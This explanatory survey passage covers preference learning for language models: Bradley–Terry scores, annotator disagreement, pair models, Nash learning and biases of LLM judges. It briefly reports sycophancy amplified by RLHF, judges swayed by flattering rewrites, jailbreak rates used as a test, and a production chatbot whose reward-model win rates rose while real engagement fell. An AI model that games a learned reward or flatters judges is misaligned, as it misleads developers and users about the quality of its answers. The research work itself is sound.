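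In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues learned scores from two sets of preferences. Both sets had the same best-fitting scores, but only one followed the Bradley–Terry model. With about 131,000 triplets, the learned scores came close to the best-fitting scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 0.028 for the set that followed the model and 0.066 for the set that did not. More data brings the learned scores closer to the best-fitting ones, but it cannot remove the error that the best-fitting scores have when preferences do not follow the model.

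When preferences contain a cycle, no scores can reproduce all the probabilities, so the fitted Bradley–Terry scores are a compromise that can even reverse a comparison between groups of answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs such an example with two groups of two answers. The average log-odds between the groups favour the first group, largely because one of its answers beats an answer in the second group 98% of the time. Yet the fitted scores are higher on average for the second group.

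Even when the model is right, limited data can leave the order uncertain. A fitted score orders two answers correctly if its error in their gap is smaller than the true gap, so larger gaps make learning easier. Pukdee and colleagues also define connectivity, which is low when two scorers can agree on the training comparisons but disagree about the test answers. They trained linear scorers on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions:

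| Training data | Average gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP led to better results than the two safety-related datasets despite smaller gaps, which fits the theory. But the comparison covers only four datasets, and UltraFeedback also had the advantage of matching the test.

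### Annotators who differ in hidden ways

A common reason the model fails is that the data come from people with different preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator followed.

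If the data cover all pairs equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank the options by Borda count, which is each option's average chance of beating another. This is because fitting the model matches each option's expected number of wins to its actual number. An option's expected wins rise with its score, so an option with more actual wins must have a higher score.

Take the 100 voters who illustrated the Borda count earlier. Suppose they are now annotators who assign these utilities to answers A, B and C, and always choose the answer with the higher utility:

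| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of annotators | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 44% of annotators | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5% of annotators | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 5.10 | 1.44 | 0.54 |
| Average chance of winning | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Fitted Bradley–Terry score | 0.71 | 1.33 | 0 |

A wins both its comparisons, as label 1 did, and has by far the highest average utility. But the fitted scores put B first and predict that B will beat A 65% of the time, when the true figure is 49%. A regression on the utilities would recover the averages and put A first. The won-or-lost classifier would put B first, as the Bradley–Terry model does, because both rank answers by their chance of winning.

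The result depends on which pairs the data include. If nobody compared B with C, the Bradley–Terry model would fit the remaining results exactly and put A slightly ahead of both.

No method can always recover the average utilities from such comparisons. If the first group gave A a utility of 2 instead of 10, every choice would stay the same, but A's average would fall to 1.02, below B's. But Siththaranjan and colleagues find that the fitted scores generally have the same order as the average utilities when the hidden differences affect every option independently and in the same way, as in Thurstone's Case V.

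In an example from the same paper, a college-advice chatbot learns mainly from high-income students, who would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Learning from comparisons makes it mention the grants less, although the few students who need them would benefit greatly. Averaging utilities would protect those students, but it could also let a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

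The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If 45 of every 51 annotators in the table's first group falsely claimed to prefer C to B, the average chances of winning would become 0.51 for A and 0.495 for both B and C, so their favourite, A, would come first.

Pairwise data may not be enough to find the hidden groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a proof that identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers. Different mixtures of rankings can produce identical pairwise probabilities, as in Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz's example, where every probability was 0.5.

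Siththaranjan and colleagues instead try to detect disagreement without identifying the groups. Their reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores, with a wider spread where hidden context matters more. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and sets

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

In Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian process, the extra variance represented a lack of data and shrank as comparisons accumulated, but here it represents disagreement, which more data does not remove. A second version assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels.

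They tested both versions on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. In the version with means and standard deviations, the answers explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The lower share for the combined data revealed the conflict between the two instructions, even though the model was not given the instruction behind each choice.

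The experimenters then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the scorer rated the harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious versions scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its score distribution, which penalizes answers that annotators disagree about.

| Scorer | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
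|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Bradley–Terry | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Bradley–Terry | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, using the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Compared with the ordinary scorer, the cautious version with fixed levels nearly halved the jailbreak rate but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. Learning a distribution was not enough by itself, since both new models had higher jailbreak rates than the ordinary scorer when they used the distribution's mean. The cautious score is still a single number for each answer, so it remains a utility function.

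## Models that compare two answers directly, 2023 to 2026

Most reward models described so far read one answer at a time. A language model can instead read a prompt and two answers and output the probability that the first is better. Such a pair model is a preference predicate, so it can represent cyclic preferences, which no score can.

To build one for text summaries, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, started from a language model with instructions to read a text and two summaries and output 1 or 2 for the better summary. They converted the model's output for one chosen token into a probability P and trained the model on human comparisons. If people preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ for prompt x, the losses of a pair model and a scorer are

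pair model: −ln P(y⁺ over y⁻ | x)

scorer: −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Both losses are logistic. The scorer has to score each text separately and subtract one score from the other to get the log-odds, while the pair model computes the log-odds from both texts at once.

Munos and colleagues trained a pair model and a scorer, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 comparisons of summaries. On a test set of high-confidence comparisons, the pair model's accuracy peaked at about 0.78 and the scorer's at about 0.76. Reading two texts side by side may make their differences easier to detect, so this small advantage isn't evidence of cyclic preferences. On RewardBench, by contrast, Wang and colleagues' best scorer beat all their pair models.

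The two kinds of model also differ in what they learn from unlimited data. For each pair of answers, the pair model's target is the share of people who prefer the first, regardless of which pairs the developer collected. Fitted Bradley–Terry scores depend on the choice of pairs whenever the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Munos and colleagues therefore expect a pair model to last longer. As the policy changes and produces new kinds of answers, a developer can keep the pair model and add data to it, but would have to retrain the scorer. They concede that with limited data, a pair model too is less accurate on answers unlike those in its training data.

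### The order of presentation

A language model reads text from left to right, so "A then B" and "B then A" are different inputs and can lead to contradictory results. Suppose a pair model gives A a 0.70 chance of being better when A comes first, and gives B a 0.60 chance when B comes first. Antisymmetry requires the two probabilities to sum to 1, but they sum to 1.30.

One remedy is to put the better answer first in a random half of the training examples, so that the model can't reduce its loss by favouring a position. *CharacterFlywheel* uses this method. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that the outputs of such models remain highly asymmetric.

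A more reliable remedy is to run the model in both orders and average the results. In the example, A gets 0.70 in one order and 0.40 in the other, so its average is 0.55 and B's is 0.45. The averages always sum to 1, but comparing every pair of 16 answers takes 240 calls instead of 120. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that for stronger models this reduced the bias more than showing each pair once in a random order, with reductions of 17% to 44%.

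Averaging over both answer orders cannot recover information that the model never used. A model that always picks the first answer will produce a cycle if the pairs are ordered A before B, B before C, and C before A. Running it in both orders removes the cycle, but only by turning all three verdicts into ties.

### The general preference model

The general preference model of Zhang and colleagues avoids both the order problem and the cost of reading every pair. It reads each answer once and converts it into a list of numbers, or embedding. In the simplest version, each embedding has two numbers, and the log-odds of a over b are

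a₂b₁ − a₁b₂

Swapping a and b changes the sign, so the model is antisymmetric however it is trained. Apart from the sign, Pahikkala's kernel gives the same formula for items with two features, but here a language model learns the features.

If every embedding has the form (1, r), the formula reduces to r_a − r_b, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If the embeddings are instead unit vectors at angles θ_a and θ_b, the log-odds are sin(θ_a − θ_b). Placing A at 240°, B at 120° and C at 0° gives a cycle:

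| Preference | Difference in angle | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 120° | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| B over C | 120° | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| C over A | −240°, equivalent to 120° | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The same formula can represent an ordinary ranking if the vectors lie within half a circle. With A at 60°, B at 30° and C at 0°, A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.62 each, and A beats C with probability 0.70.

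In longer embeddings, each pair of numbers adds another term of this kind, and the model weights the terms according to the prompt. One term might reflect helpfulness and another style. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any even number n of answers, embeddings of n numbers can reproduce every antisymmetric table of log-odds. A fixed-length embedding therefore still limits which tables the model can represent when there are many answers. For 16 answers, the language model runs 16 times, as a scorer would, and simple arithmetic on the embeddings then gives all 120 comparisons.

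Zhang and colleagues trained this model and a Bradley–Terry scorer on about 80,000 comparisons and tested both on RewardBench:

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | 2 numbers | 4 numbers | 6 numbers | 8 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.4 | 82.3 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 91.9 | 91.9 |

Every version beat the scorer, but the gain was much smaller with the larger language model. The extra dimensions may make training easier or help the model fit its training data. The ability to represent cycles cannot directly explain the gain, because each RewardBench prompt has only one better and one worse answer, and a score can order any single pair correctly.

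In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues built cycles from UltraFeedback, whose answers have ratings for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. In one such cycle, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. The general preference model predicted 100% of the preferences in all four datasets, and the Bradley–Terry scorer predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. A scorer can get at most two of the three preferences in a cycle right, so its best result was close to the limit of 66.7%. The test shows that the general preference model can learn cycles, but these cycles came from switching criteria between comparisons, and nobody had expressed them as overall preferences.

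The benefits for training a policy are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues trained language models with each kind of reward and had GPT-4-Turbo compare their answers with its own. The general preference model led to a higher win rate in all 12 comparisons, but also to longer answers, which in the most extreme case averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for the Bradley–Terry scorer. After a correction for length, the scorer did better in ten of the 12.

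### Nash learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning usually maximises a score, and a predicate doesn't provide one. Munos and colleagues replace the score with a contest between policies. Let P(π over π′) be the probability that an answer from policy π beats an answer from policy π′, averaged over prompts. The objective is to find the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π over π′)

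In other words, they choose the policy that does best against its strongest rival. Any policy has a win rate of 1/2 against itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The chosen policy guarantees exactly 1/2, so no rival beats it on average. Two players who both use this policy are in a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits an earlier paper by Wang, Liu and Jin with first considering this objective.

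If one answer beats all the others, the solution is to always give that answer. If the preferences form a cycle, the solution has to be a mixture of answers. Munos and colleagues illustrate this with three groups of people, each with a firm opinion about only one pair of answers. For example, suppose 35% of people always prefer A to B, 35% always prefer B to C, and 30% always prefer C to A, and each group is evenly split on the other pairs. Then A beats B with probability 0.35 + 0.65/2 = 0.675, B beats C with probability 0.675, and C beats A with probability 0.65.

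A policy that always answers A loses to one that always answers C, which loses to one that always answers B, which loses to A. The solution gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. Against this mixture, a rival that always answers A wins with probability

0.35 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.675 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.5

Rivals that always answer B or always answer C also win exactly half the time, so no combination of the three can do better.

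Bradley–Terry scores fitted to all pairs equally would put A slightly ahead, and a policy that maximised the score would always answer A. If the group that prefers C to A grew from 30% to 36% and the others shrank to 32% each, C would score highest, and the policy would always answer C. The mixture would change only to 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32. Munos and colleagues argue that a mixture represents a divided population better and is less sensitive to small changes in it.

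When there is no cycle, however, the Nash solution may give no weight to a large minority. Among the 100 annotators in the previous section's table, 51 prefer A to everything else, so the solution is always A, even though the other 49 rank it last. B would have the highest Bradley–Terry score. Like other methods that learn from comparisons alone, Nash learning also doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

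Maximising the average score and maximising the chance of winning can favour different policies, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose three answers have scores of 0, ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and ln 9 ≈ 2.20, and a policy may give the best answer only if it gives the worst one twice as often. Mixing the best and worst answers in this ratio gives an average score of 2.20/3 ≈ 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the middle answer. Yet the middle answer beats this mixture 50.5% of the time. Penalising divergence from the original model can have a similar effect to this constraint.

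### Training against a moving rival

To find the solution, Munos and colleagues train the policy against a rival. In each step, the policy π generates one answer, y, and the rival generates another, y′. The reward for y is

P(y over y′) − 1/2 − τ ln(π(y) / μ(y))

where μ is the original model and τ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from it.

The choice of rival matters. If the rival is the current policy itself, training may circle around the solution, because the best response to A is C, the best response to C is B, and so on. Only the average of all the past policies is then sure to approach the solution, and storing many copies of a language model is expensive. The authors' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead uses a rival partway between the current policy and the original model, with probabilities proportional to

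π(y)^(1−β) × μ(y)^β

If β is 0.5, the original model gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 each, and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, then the rival gives them about 0.67 and 0.33. For a version that stores a separate probability for each answer, Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to the solution of the penalized contest. After T steps, its divergence from the solution is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

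They tested a neural-network version on summaries, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge:

| Policy | Wins against the original model | Wins against the policy trained with a scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a scorer | 99.0% | |
| Rival is the current policy (β = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Rival is the original model (β = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

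Nash-MD with β = 0.125 beat every other policy in the experiment. Training only against the original model worked badly, probably because that model soon became too easy to beat. Munos and colleagues don't present the results as proof that Nash learning is better than training with a scorer. They used different learned preference models for the two approaches, one slightly more accurate than the other, and did not try to optimise the settings.

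### Pairwise preferences in long-term decisions

Each decision in these experiments was a single summary. A robot may make thousands of decisions in a row, and a policy that depended on the robot's whole history would be hard to store or train. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) extend the contest between policies to long sequences of decisions, a setting they call a Markov decision contest.

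The predicate compares two moments, each consisting of a situation and the action taken in it. It gives a signed margin, which is positive if the first moment is better. To compare two policies, one draws a random moment from the long-run behaviour of each and averages the margin over many draws. A policy is optimal if this average is not negative against any other policy. If the margin is a difference between two rewards, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with an average reward.

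Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy can depend on the current situation alone, although it may have to pick actions at random, as in the mixture of A, B and C. They also show that a computer can find an exact solution in polynomial time. With ten situations and three actions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies that always take the same action in the same situation. A standard method for solving games would need a variable for each of these policies, while their linear program needs 41 variables in total.

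For larger problems, they propose an algorithm that repeats three steps:

1. Measure how often the current policy produces each moment.
2. Give each moment a temporary reward, equal to its average margin over moments drawn from the policy's own behaviour.
3. Calculate the long-term value of each action under these rewards, and make the better actions more probable with Hedge, the algorithm that Cohen and colleagues used to weight their ranking experts.

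The resulting policy's behaviour matches the average over all rounds. After K rounds, its possible disadvantage against the best rival is proportional to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

These results assume that every fixed policy settles into a single long-run pattern, wherever it starts. The predicate also compares moments one pair at a time, so it can express a preference about a whole sequence, such as visiting two places in a particular order, only if the description of each situation records the relevant history.

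The experiments covered 13 simulated control tasks of up to 2,048 steps and used no human judgements. Eleven tasks used ordinary rewards, converted into margins. The other two had cyclic preferences. In one of them, a walking robot's behaviour was preferred if it did better on at least two of three criteria, the same rule that explained the cycles in May's marriage experiment. In 12 of the 13 tasks, the new algorithm's confidence interval for learning efficiency was above that of an earlier self-play method or overlapped with it. Colaço Carr and colleagues conclude that their algorithm learns significantly more efficiently, but this tally is weaker evidence than 12 clear wins would be because it includes overlaps.

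### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models with no special training as judges, often to rank other models. The judge can compare two answers or grade each one separately. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily irrelevant features of style influence each method.

Four open language models served as judges. The pairwise judge could choose either answer or a tie, and saw each pair in both orders. The single-answer judge gave grades from 1 to 7. In one experiment, the judges first assessed pairs of answers to general questions. Another model, told not to change the facts, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, and the judges assessed the pair again. In a second experiment, a program had checked that both answers followed all the formatting instructions, so the correct verdict was a tie.

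| Judge | Reversed verdicts: single grades | Reversed verdicts: pairwise | Ties between equal answers: single grades | Ties between equal answers: pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

On average, rewriting reversed about 35% of the pairwise verdicts but only 9% of those based on single grades. Larger judges were no more resistant than smaller ones. When two answers are equally good on the stated criterion, a pairwise judge apparently uses some other difference to choose between them.

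A judge that gave every answer a 7 would have low sensitivity and never reverse a verdict, but it could not tell good answers from bad ones. Tripathi and colleagues therefore compared correct answers with answers that broke one, two or three formatting instructions. With the original answers, both methods usually identified the correct one, especially when the other broke several instructions. Rewriting the faulty answer to sound more assertive sharply reduced pairwise accuracy when that answer broke one or two instructions, but had little effect on single grades.

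These results favour single grades for checking clear requirements. They are weaker evidence about open-ended quality, where two answers may get the same grade even though one is better. In Wang and colleagues' data, for example, human annotators often preferred one of two answers that they had rated equally helpful. The experiment with general questions also had no correct verdicts for comparison, so its reversal rate measures the influence of style, not the number of mistakes.

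The difference can affect public rankings of language models. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked of six models to be more assertive. Those three models rose sharply in the ranking based on pairwise verdicts, but much less in the one based on single grades.

### Cycles from judge error and cycles in human preferences

Pairwise judges can also contradict themselves. Xu and colleagues had two language models compare the answers of three other models to the same instruction, showing each pair in both orders and averaging. The table gives the share of instructions on which the three verdicts were non-transitive:

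| Models compared | Judge: GPT-4-Turbo | Judge: GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| First clearly better than second, second clearly better than third | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| First clearly better than second, second and third similar | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| First and second similar, second clearly better than third | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| First and second similar, second and third similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was close to this, which suggests that it could barely tell the answers apart. Xu and colleagues found that position bias contributed to the cycles but was not the only cause. In a smaller test by Tripathi and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge gave non-transitive verdicts in 10.8% of cases, and a 70-billion-parameter one did so in 7.6%.

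Cycles cause problems when models are ranked by comparing each one with a fixed baseline. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, using C as the baseline puts B above A, even though A beats B. When Xu and colleagues averaged verdicts over all instructions, no cycles remained among 20 models, but the rankings still depended on the baseline. They therefore compared every pair of models with a pairwise predicate and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the verdicts to produce the final ranking. This raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%, and the Kendall correlation from 82.1% to 86.3%. Adding a model to a list of 20 this way takes 19 or 20 matchups, but a tournament that picks each opponent based on the results so far needs only five.

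Removing cycles makes sense if they are mistakes, but cycles can also reflect what people prefer. A person's preferences can be cyclic if the person follows a rule like May's, in which different attributes decide different comparisons. A group's majority preferences can be cyclic even if each member's ranking is transitive, as in the earlier example of three voters. Asking more people from the same population would not remove that kind of cycle.

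The cycles measured in language-model judges look mostly like errors. They were much more common with the weaker judge, and with GPT-4-Turbo they were most common when all the models were similar. A stronger test would repeat the comparisons and check whether the cycles run more often in one direction. The Bradley–Terry model predicts some cycles by chance, equally often in each direction, so only a consistent excess in one direction would be evidence against a utility score. Neither study reports such a test or compares the judges' cycles with human verdicts on the same answers. The judges in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may make fewer of these errors.

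### Both kinds of model in production

*CharacterFlywheel* provides one of the most closely matched comparisons of the two representations. The system trains the language models behind Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For this experiment, three annotators independently chose the more engaging of two replies. The developers then trained a scorer and a pair model on the same labels, starting both from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The table gives their accuracy on test pairs for which all three annotators agreed:

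| Training labels | Scorer | Pair model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| Only unanimous choices | 70.9% | 72.9% |
| All choices, including contradictory ones | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| One annotator's choice for each pair, picked at random | 71.0% | 72.5% |

The pair model was ahead by 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points after training, similar to the difference Munos and colleagues found with summaries. On test pairs labelled by one randomly chosen annotator, it was ahead by 0.5 to 2.6 points, but neither model exceeded 62%, because those labels were much noisier. The developers don't report margins of error.

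Despite this advantage, the developers use the pair model only for evaluation, alongside the scorer. Using both models didn't prevent a problem with the twelfth version of the chatbot. According to the reward models, its replies won 70.7% of comparisons with the previous version on prompts from the public, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. In a week-long trial, the number of users who engaged with it barely changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning sign. The discrepancy that exposed the problem was between two sources of prompts, so it doesn't show whether a pair model is harder to exploit than a scorer.
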